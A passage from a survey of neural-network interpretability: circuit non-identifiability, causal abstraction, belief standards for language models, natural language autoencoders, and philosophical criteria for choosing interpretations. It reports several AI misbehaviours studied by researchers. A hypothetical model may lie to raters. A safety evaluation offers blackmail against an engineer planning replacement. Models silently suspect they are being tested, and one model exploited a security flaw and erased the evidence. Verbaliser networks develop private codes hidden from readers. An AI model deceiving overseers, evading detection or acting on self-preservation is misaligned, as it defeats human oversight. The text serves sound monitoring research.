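| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
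| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two algorithms always give the same output, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. The network in the example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues removed its parts in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations.

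A neuron can be interpreted as more than one logic gate. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. It computes "or" if we count activations above 0.3 as 1, but "and" if we count only those above 0.7. The gates assigned to later neurons have to be consistent with that choice, but the circuits still had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total, not counting those that only swap 0 and 1.

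A second method starts from an algorithm and searches for neurons that carry out its steps. Researchers test a proposed match by making the same change in the algorithm and the network. For example, they run the network on the inputs 0 and 0, but replace the activations that supposedly hold "A or B" with those from a run on 0 and 1. The same change turns the first algorithm's output from 0 to 1, so the network's output should also change to 1. The proportion of such tests in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. If they always agree, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that changing the algorithm's steps and changing the corresponding network states have matching effects. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches with the network, including some for each algorithm.

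Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the effect levelled off after about four gates.

Some of these explanations could be true together, since a network may contain two circuits that each compute XOR. An interpreter has more trouble when the same neuron can be labelled "or" or "and", depending on where we draw the line between 0 and 1. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra component is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. These networks are far smaller than a language model, but the researchers also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of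 a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

### When any network matches any algorithm

In the XOR example, particular neurons carried each step of the algorithm. Large networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers first convert a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, change one of them, and convert the list back. This conversion is part of the mapping between network and algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if the conversion can be any reversible function.

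They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can
- no layer loses any information about the input
- at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair one with each step of the algorithm and leave at least one over in every layer
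- the network gives the right answers on the task

The proof works because the mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. Since no layer loses information, the activations identify the input, so the mapping can look up the value the algorithm would reach for that input and store it as one of the new numbers. The remaining numbers preserve everything else. When a researcher changes the stored value, the mapping looks up the output the algorithm would now give and converts the list back into activations that make the network produce it. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist. Every intervention therefore has the same effect as it would in the algorithm, whatever the network would naturally have done.

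Newman objected that any collection with enough members can be given any structure. The theorem extends his objection to causal structure. It covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm could reach on some input, as researchers' interventions normally do.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that ordinary training can find such mappings. They tested Pythia language models on sentences about two people, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text stops at "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal step, which records whether the person giving was named first or second. With a sufficiently flexible mapping, the algorithm matched networks of every size with 100% accuracy, even before the networks were trained, when their weights were random. The untrained networks could not do the task at all, so this result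 goes beyond the theorem.

A random network can produce such a match because its activations differ from one sentence to the next, and the mapping can use those differences to compute who gave the mango to whom. So a perfect score with an unrestricted mapping is not evidence that the network itself carries out the algorithm.

### Limiting the mapping

One remedy is to allow only linear mappings, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. The theorem does not apply to these. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. A trained network's success on this test is more informative because an untrained network fails it.

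Networks may not store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear mapping also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, which suggests that even the linear mapping had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings in this case, but admit that they cannot formally justify this.

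An interpreter can also test a mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. A mapping that correctly identified where the network records the order of the names should have been accurate on new names too. This test rules out mappings that amount to memorised tables, but only for the kinds of material tested.

The complexity of the mapping is also informative. An eight-layer mapping matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of the network's training, but mappings with one or two layers did so only later, when the network had learned more. Researchers could therefore compare the simplest mapping that works on a trained network with the simplest that works on the same network before training. However, they have no agreed way to decide how much an extra layer must improve accuracy to be justified.

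Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare networks without first identifying the algorithm each one uses. They count two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks could implement both. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its performance on the task. They then measure how well a linear mapping converts one network's activations into another's. If a network resembles another network's variants about as closely as it resembles its own variants, the two networks probably work the same way.

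The method did well on networks that the researchers built by hand to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Some networks sorted the numbers and others counted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For sentences like the one about the mango, agreement was 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them. This difference between the families fits earlier circuit analyses.

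This lets researchers group networks even though each one can be described in many ways. The grouping still depends on which mappings they allow. Sun and Toneva note that if every mapping is allowed, an uninformative interpretation fits every circuit. The method also does not show what any state represents. It might show that the model in the office works like one trained on an inspector's reports, but researchers would still have to interpret "locked" in both.

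A more relaxed reply is that an explanation only needs to help people predict and control a network, so it does not matter if several do. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The reply is reasonable if the explanations make the same predictions about every possible intervention. If they have done so only on the tests run so far, anyone who cares about prediction has a reason to keep testing, as the company does with "locked" and "looks locked to the rater".

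### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest combining several tests, because each one alone allows too many rival interpretations. They want to find an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the model's output. They propose four standards, which a state can meet to varying degrees, and leave open whether any language model has a state that meets them.

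Accuracy requires that most of the sentences the state marks as true are true, on subjects where the model could have learned the truth and researchers already know it. Accuracy is required because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if true ones help to explain its success. Davidson likewise thought that an interpreter must begin by assuming that a speaker is right about most obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

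Researchers can use only uncontroversial sentences for this test, so the true ones are largely the same as those that are easy to check online or that most Westerners believe. Some probes also fail in a more basic way, on negation. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80% accurate on statements of common fact, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements.

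Coherence requires the truth marks to obey logic and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a state that marks both "even" and "odd" as true is not much like a belief. A method that reads the mark for "Paris is in France" should also work for compound sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". The weakness of contrast-consistent search shows why coherence is not sufficient.

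Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work for cities, numbers and every other subject. If it does, researchers can use the method on questions whose answers they do not know. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern that distinguished true from false statements about cities was different for negated statements, which is some evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly for practical reasons. A model could keep track of the truth differently for different subjects, which would make its beliefs harder to read but no less real.

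The use standard requires the model to rely on the state as believers rely on their beliefs. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations so that it represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false instead of true. If the model then stops recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, that is evidence of use. This standard is hard to test in general, because a liar and an honest speaker both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently.

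### Which rivals the standards exclude

Suppose researchers find a state in the office model that seems to mark "The door is locked" as true or false. To find out what it tracks, they repeat the inspector's test 100 times, always with the door unlocked and the camera frozen on a picture of it locked. The standards can rule out only some of the candidates for what the state tracks.

| What the state might track | What could exclude it |
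|---|---|
| Whether the sentence contains the word "locked" | Coherence, because "The door is not locked" should get the opposite mark |
| What the picture shows | Accuracy in the 100 new cases, and uniformity, because no picture bears on "Seven is larger than two" |
| What the lock's record shows | Accuracy if the record is sometimes wrong, and uniformity |
| What the rater would believe | Accuracy in the 100 new cases |
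| What the inspector would believe | Accuracy, but only where someone can show that the inspector is wrong |
| The doormat, on the permuted interpretation | None of the four |

The rater's beliefs are harder to rule out than the picture, because the rater has coherent opinions about sums and cities as well as doors. Only accuracy can rule them out, and a high overall score is not enough, because a state that tracked the rater's beliefs would have been right in 992 of the original 1,000 cases. The researchers need cases in which they know the rater is mistaken.

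The standard of use helps determine whether the model is dishonest, which further conversation could not easily settle. Suppose the network has one state that follows the picture and another that follows the lock's record. The model can also send a guard to lock the door. The researchers reverse each state in turn. If reversing the picture state changes what the model prints, but only reversing the record state changes whether it sends the guard, the record guides what the model does about the door. Its printed answer would be a lie, or a trained habit of repeating what the picture shows. If the answer and the guard both depend on the picture state, dishonesty becomes less likely. The model might then have a false belief about the door, or "locked" might mean "looks locked to the rater".

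The four standards don't rule out the interpretation that swaps the door with the doormat, because they concern only which sentences a state marks as true and what the model does as a result. A probe that is 99% accurate on the intended interpretation is equally accurate on the permuted one. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately set questions of reference aside. An interpreter like the one Chalmers describes could also use the network's history and surroundings, but only with a theory of what states represent, such as teleosemantics.

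## Translating internal states into English

A probe tests an activation for one property, which researchers have to choose beforehand. Someone who probed the office model for "locked" would not find out that it was also tracking what the rater expected to see. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require choosing a property beforehand. They train one network to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

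### Turning an activation into text and back

The activation comes from a target model, the language model that researchers want to interpret. A natural language autoencoder consists of two altered copies of that model:

- The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. At one position, the prompt contains the activation itself where the vector for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs.
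- The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original activation.

The error for one activation is the squared distance between the original list and the reconstructed one. To find it, subtract each number from its counterpart, square the differences and add them up. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to small errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as a score:

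score = 1 − (average error) / (average error if the guess is always the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a guess no better than the mean scores 0.

A fresh copy of the target model writes nonsense when an activation replaces a word, so supervised training comes before reward training. The researchers cut texts off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They then used Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features of each text that mattered most for predicting what came next. For a text that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", the summary included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. The score after this stage was about 0.3 to 0.4. Reward training, which does not use Claude's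 summaries, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### A translation without a dictionary

The score measures how well the reconstructor decodes what the verbaliser writes, so a high score does not require the words to have their ordinary meanings. Suppose an activation is a pair of numbers, (1, 0) when the text is about a rabbit and (0, 1) when it is about a cat. The verbaliser can write "rabbit" or "cat", and each network can either use these words as English speakers do or swap their meanings.

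| Verbaliser | Reconstructor | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | Swapped | 0 | 1 |
| English | Swapped | 2 | −3 |
| Swapped | English | 2 | −3 |

If both networks swap the words, they get a perfect score even though every description is false in English. Lewis's sender and receiver were equally free to choose a code.

Longer descriptions do not remove this freedom. The verbaliser could apply any reversible rule that turns each possible description into another, such as swapping "is being tested" and "is not being tested" wherever they occur. If the reconstructor reversed the rule before reading, every reconstruction would be the same as before.

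Claude's summaries are the nearest thing the two networks have to a dictionary, but Claude wrote them from the texts without seeing the activations. The summaries therefore connect activations with what the texts were about and how they might continue. People can use the text to check a description that mentions a rabbit, but not one that says the target suspects it is being tested. Training also included no activations from a model known to have that suspicion.

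### What keeps the descriptions in English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also add a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which grows as the verbaliser's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the supervised stage (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). As in the signalling game, this makes the verbaliser more likely to keep the code it started with, including any mistakes it picked up from Claude's summaries.

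The supervised stage matters too. In some early runs without it, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went on rising.

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor did not rely much on exact wording. But these tests could miss swapped meanings. A reconstructor that had learned to treat "cat" as a sign of rabbits might well treat the French "chat" the same way.

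An experiment on rhyme gives better evidence, because it depends on how the target model itself uses English. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, with matching changes such as "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". If the verbaliser and reconstructor had been using "rabbit" and "mouse" for other things, the edit would have been unlikely to change the rhyme in this way.

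### High scores with unsupported claims

A verbaliser that writes ordinary English can still make false claims. One description of a text on Korean history referred to a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions got a text's theme right more often than its details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same during reward training, even as the score improved.

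In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined why descriptions can score well despite such claims, using a verbaliser and reconstructor released for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions, one at a time, and checked whether each change made the reconstruction worse. The unaltered descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the changes made a detectable difference. The score stayed high when the descriptions were paraphrased but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended on the general subject of the text.

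The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. When Dingeto tried it on a topic that the activation was known to contain, it detected the topic only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true figure would be about 7%. A claim that makes no difference to the reconstruction may still be true, but the reward does not favour a true detail over a false one when both lead to the same reconstruction. Probes recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject, which suggests that the activations never contained many of the details.

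Dingeto found a different problem in small networks trained on stories and marketplace scenes. A fixed template generated these texts, so the correct description of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. In one case the coded words concerned a detail the target had not yet read, so they could not have described anything in its activation.

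A reconstructor trained without seeing the coded descriptions made the codes detectable. With the original reconstructor, between 53% and 89% of the claims in the coded positions affected the reconstruction. With the independent one, only 8% to 23% did, though true claims still affected the reconstruction. The independent reconstructor served the same purpose as a human rater who reads English, because it did not adapt to the verbaliser's code. The coded words had gained a new use between the verbaliser and the original reconstructor, as "punk" did in the translation experiment, but anyone who read the descriptions as English would have been misled.

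Dingeto did not find such codes in the released Qwen verbaliser. There, the main problem was that many details were missing from the activation.

### Training the target model to be readable

Adjusting only the verbaliser did not solve these problems. When Dingeto rewarded it for claims that affected the reconstruction, it restructured its sentences, which raised the reward, but a separate check found no increase in the number of claims that mattered. Training the target model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions was worse, because it removed information that probes could previously read.

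Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, is to train the target model on a second task alongside predicting text. Small classifiers attached to the network must predict chosen facts from its activations, and training adjusts the whole network to help them:

total loss = text-prediction loss + w × classifier loss

The number w sets the weight of the second task. On the artificial texts, new probes could then recover the chosen facts perfectly, and text prediction was almost unharmed. New verbalisers described those facts correctly nearly every time, and no private codes appeared.

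The remedy worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. New verbalisers stated the chosen content correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, though they almost never did so for a model trained without RECAP. But the new probes were useful for checking the verbaliser. Given one true claim and one false claim, a probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto also edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high. Probes on the RECAP model still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% for probes on the ordinary model, which is close to chance.

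RECAP requires developers to decide in advance what the target should make readable and to supply correct labels for it. If the company used its raters' labels for "locked", the second task would train the office model to make "looks locked to the rater" easy to read, and the probes would reproduce the raters' 8 mistakes.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction of an activation from its description shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could identify it, as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat, and still be wrong about what the activation does in the target model.

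Researchers prefer tests whose results do not depend on the explanation being tested. For example, one study found that when Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas, an internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had nothing to do with states, replacing it should not have produced that answer.

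The rhyme experiment tested a description by intervention, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies more strongly to descriptions that nobody has tested this way. They also question what such interventions show about beliefs. In another experiment, a prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and adjusted Claude's activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. They took this as evidence that the description had captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change to the activation may have acted like a new line in the prompt. The activation influenced the answer, but it might have represented an instruction or a leaning towards certain answers instead of a belief.

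The same disagreement affects attempts to use these descriptions to detect whether a model suspects a test. In one safety evaluation, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it. It chose not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of one activation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation in this way. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the share of conversations flagged.

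Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state responds to the difference between evaluations and ordinary use. But a state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts or exam formatting would give the same results. Researchers could help separate these explanations by using conversations in which a real customer pastes in an exam question, along with tests that look like everyday requests except for a clue that they are tests. A state that represented being tested should respond to the disguised tests but not to the customer's question, and one that represented exam formatting should do the opposite.

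Even then, a language model would have written the description, so its words would need interpreting too. On the inheritance view, "door" in a description refers to doors because it does in English. That settles what the description means, but not what the activation represents. Someone could keep the doormat interpretation by reinterpreting "door" in the description to match.

### Tests with known answers

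In some experiments, researchers avoid the problem of unknown beliefs by training a model to hide something they already know. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word, such as "moon" or "salt", with 20 such models for each of four original models. The researchers gave each altered model and its original the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and had a verbaliser describe the difference.

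The secret word appeared in descriptions of most of the altered models, most often at tokens before the user's message, when the text had not yet included anything about a secret. Most of the words also appeared far more often in descriptions of the model concealing them than in descriptions of the others. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which the verbaliser mentioned for almost every model.

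Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two verbalisers further on such differences, adding a bonus for naming the right word. On models with secret words that this training had not covered, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

These results count against a swapped code, at least for the secret words, because a verbaliser that consistently swapped "moon" and "salt" would have named the wrong word. They are weaker evidence of what the altered model represents about the word. Descriptions that named the word mostly came from different positions from those that mentioned hints or secrecy, so a reader might learn that "moon" was important without learning that the model was hiding it.

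Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether English descriptions of a model's activations contain knowledge that the model does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. They worded the questions in 32 ways, and with almost every wording Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Qwen had no special training in decoding the descriptions, so their ordinary English meaning must have carried useful information.

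But higher reconstruction scores did not always mean more useful descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser 500 rounds of reward training. Scores on all their tests rose greatly in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the verbaliser did worse on the books' historical periods and was less able to name a plausible method behind Qwen's answers to maths problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that helps more with reconstruction may displace information useful to an investigator.

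They also tried rewarding true claims directly, with another language model as the judge. Fifty rounds of this at the end of training made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge could check claims only against the text, so this training does not directly correct false claims about what the target believes or intends.

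### Readers trained to answer questions

Another approach is to train the reader network on questions whose answers researchers already know. An activation oracle is a language model trained this way to answer questions about activations. For example, researchers might instruct a model to discuss quantum mechanics, record an activation from the conversation that follows, and train the oracle to answer a question about what the assistant is doing. The labelled answers rule out swapped codes on the subjects they cover.

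The labels cover only cases where researchers know the answer, as with the reporter in the diamond vault. An oracle trained on a model's instructions might learn to report what someone with those instructions would probably think, and still answer every training question correctly.

A question can also prompt an oracle to make a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes in wording moved their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. One oracle, asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about making brand names memorable. The researchers think an unprompted description is stronger evidence, because a verbaliser that mentions Russian without being asked about it did not get the idea from the question.

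Oracles did slightly better than natural language autoencoders in a comparison by Blasi Núñez and colleagues. An AI investigator tried to work out how three models had been trained to give harmful advice, and was graded on a scale of 1 to 5. It averaged 3.18 with an oracle, 2.67 with an autoencoder and 1.80 when it could only question the models. It averaged 3.55 with the activation difference lens, a method that requires no training. The autoencoder's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, so the investigator tended to overlook it. The comparison covered only three models, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

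Either kind of reader may reveal no more than a transcript does. Bazzani and Mossing cite experiments by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not help predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a method that doesn't train a separate reader. It proposes English phrases, such as "black hole", runs the target model on each, and measures how closely the resulting activation matches the one being interpreted. Because the method doesn't train a verbaliser and a reconstructor together, the two cannot develop a private code. The correct phrase was among the top ten results for 36.6% of prompts with one version of the method and 54.5% with another. A match shows that the model's state is similar to its state when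 it reads "black hole", but doesn't explain why that state is about black holes.

### How Anthropic uses these tools

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the first Russian word appeared. Researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. Bazzani and Mossing report a later case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview exploited a security weakness and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations called the removal an attempt to avoid detection.

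Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which publicly announced the method, said that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who read this will treat the method's descriptions as testimony, or take the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. Anthropic's researchers are more cautious in their own advice, which is to read the descriptions for recurring themes and check any findings with other methods.

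Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so its text may reveal less about how it reached an answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent for Anthropic to improve, test and deploy ways of monitoring activations directly. Natural language autoencoders can do this, but they take a lot of computation because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

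## Criteria for choosing among interpretations that fit equally well

After an interpreter has questioned the office model, frozen its camera, and read and altered its activations, several interpretations of the model's words will still fit the results, including the one in which "the door" refers to the doormat. To choose among them, the interpreter needs a criterion other than fit. The main proposals are simplicity, naturalness, charity, stability and usefulness.

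### Simplicity

An interpreter who values simplicity chooses the interpretation with the shortest full description. Scientists often compare theories this way, partly because anyone can make a theory fit the data by adding enough exceptions. The doormat interpretation seems to contain such an exception, since it changes what the words are true of for only one door and one mat. "Looks locked to the rater" also takes longer to state than "locked".

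These comparisons are based on word counts in English, and another language could reverse them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Davidson's example of an interpretation on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Another language could have a basic word, "Romesh", for the area 100 miles south of Rome. Its speakers could state Davidson's interpretation in a few words, but they would have to say that on ours, "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles north of Romesh.

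For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This difference hardly matters when one interpretation takes a far longer description than another. But the door and doormat interpretations differ by a single clause, so a change of language can easily change which one has the shorter description.

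We could instead measure simplicity by what the network has to compute. This measure can't exclude the doormat interpretation, because that interpretation describes the same network as the intended one. The measure may also favour "looks locked to the rater". The network needs only the picture and a way of judging pictures as people do to answer as the raters do, but it may have to combine several sources of information to report the position of the bolt.

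The Alignment Research Center considered a similar possibility when it judged proposals for making an AI system's reporter truthful. In many of its counterexamples, it assumed that the human simulator, which reports what people would believe, was simpler and faster than the direct translator, which reports what the system represents. Some proposals penalised a reporter for using many of the predictor's activations. The Center replied that working out what a person will believe may take fewer activations than working out what is true. Other proposals compressed the predictor's state until it contained little more than the answers to people's questions. But the most compact summary might describe what a person would believe, including their mistakes, because it could leave out every detail that means nothing to people. The Center was not sure that a network could compute such a summary, and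 expected the best one to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

Kripke argued that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but cannot answer his sceptic, who denies that there is any fact about meaning for the hypotheses to describe. Someone could reply that simplicity is part of what determines a word's meaning, rather than evidence of it. They would then need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on which language we speak.

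### Naturalness

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, held that the members of some classes have more in common than the members of others, whatever words anyone uses for them, and that these more natural classes are better candidates for what our words are true of. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, metal things than green things, and green things than grue things. Single objects also vary in how natural they are. Lewis's example of a poor candidate is the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

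Lewis took the idea of favouring natural meanings from G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist but had recommended it to realists. Merrill treated naturalness as all or nothing, but Lewis made it a matter of degree because words can have unnatural meanings. For example, "grue" has an unnatural meaning, and Lewis himself had referred to an unnatural object that included his shoe. An interpretation must therefore balance the naturalness of meanings against the truth of what people say. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that a meaning is less natural the longer its definition is in terms of perfectly natural properties. For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are basic physical ones such as mass and charge.

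The doormat interpretation does badly on naturalness. When the front door is locked, this interpretation makes "locked" true of one doormat and every locked thing except the front door. The doormat has nothing relevant in common with the doors and safes in this class. Naturalness also counts against the version of quus that differs from addition only for numbers nobody could read.

The choice between "locked" and "looks locked to the rater" depends on how much naturalness counts. "Looks locked to the rater" makes 8 more of the original 1,000 answers true. If its definition is two steps longer than that of "locked", it wins only if the penalty for each extra step is less than 4 true answers. Nobody has worked out how to count the steps from physics to door locks, or how large the penalty for each step should be. The two interpretations fit the 980 answers from the working camera equally well,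 so on those answers any penalty for extra steps favours "locked".

Lewis held that naturalness belongs to the things referred to, so it can affect what speakers mean even if they don't know about it. This is a reply to critics who may ask why a model's words should have natural meanings when neither the model nor its trainers may know which classes are natural. He thought that we plainly refer to things and that fit alone cannot explain how, so something else must help. Scholars disagree about how much he relied on naturalness in his theory of meaning. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* defends a position between the usual view, that he relied on it heavily, and the view that he relied on it much less.

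Ramidi and Scharp give reasons for caution about treating a class as natural because separately trained networks agree on it. The vectors for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have similar neighbours, including the words for "serpent" and "monster", though there are no dragons. Some familiar words, such as "hot" and "cold", also describe how things affect us. The same lukewarm water feels cold to a warmed hand and hot to a cooled one. A word can therefore have a useful and widely shared meaning that concerns appearances, so an interpreter can't reject "looks locked" merely because it concerns appearances.

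### Charity and rationality

A charitable interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right, or at least reasonable. Davidson thought interpretation could not begin without some assumption like this, because an interpreter has to work out the speaker's beliefs and meanings together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his aim was to make the speaker intelligible, which sometimes means attributing a false belief.

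In his 1974 article on interpreting Karl, Lewis proposed six principles:

- Charity: Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his circumstances.
- Rationalisation: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: he asserts only what he considers very probably true.
- Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of rules, which are as simple and uniform as possible.
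- Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
- Triangle: what he believes and means stays the same whichever language the interpreter uses to describe it.

Lewis doubted that two radically different interpretations could both perfectly satisfy all six of his principles. If someone found such a pair, he would conclude that a principle was missing. That makes his position hard to refute, because no such pair could count against it.

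A simple version of charity, which counts true answers, favours "looks locked to the rater" by 1,000 to 992. The principle of truthfulness also seems to favour it, because on the intended interpretation the model printed 8 false sentences while it had a correct record from the lock, so it may have been lying.

But some versions of charity favour interpretations on which the model's beliefs would be reasonable. The philosopher Robert Williams takes this approach, and Chalmers notes that Williams combines it with a teleosemantic account of perception. In the 8 cases where the picture conflicted with the lock's record, the raters always sided with the picture. A system that treated the raters' scores as evidence about the door could reasonably have concluded that pictures were more reliable than records. Its 8 answers would then express false but understandable beliefs, so by this standard they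 would count only slightly against the interpretation "locked".

Neither version of charity can rule out the doormat interpretation, which makes the same sentences true in every situation. Any sentence that gives evidence for a belief can be reinterpreted in the same way, so the belief looks equally reasonable on both interpretations. Davidson accepted this result and compared rival assignments of reference to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. An interpreter can use either assignment but has to use it consistently.

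The main objection to charity is that it can hide mistakes by changing what the speaker's words mean, which resembles Kripke's objection to dispositionalism. Defenders can reply that charity applies to everything a speaker says and does, not just to one group of answers. The model also uses "locked" in stories and advice, so an interpretation that makes 8 answers true may make many other sentences false.

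### Stability across models of the world

Another approach is to prefer meanings that could be translated into a very different way of describing the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when such a translation must exist. They note that babies can learn a word from a few examples, and conclude that they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before hearing the word.

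Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model that assigns probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent variable, something its owner uses to explain the observations but does not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell assume that:

- Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
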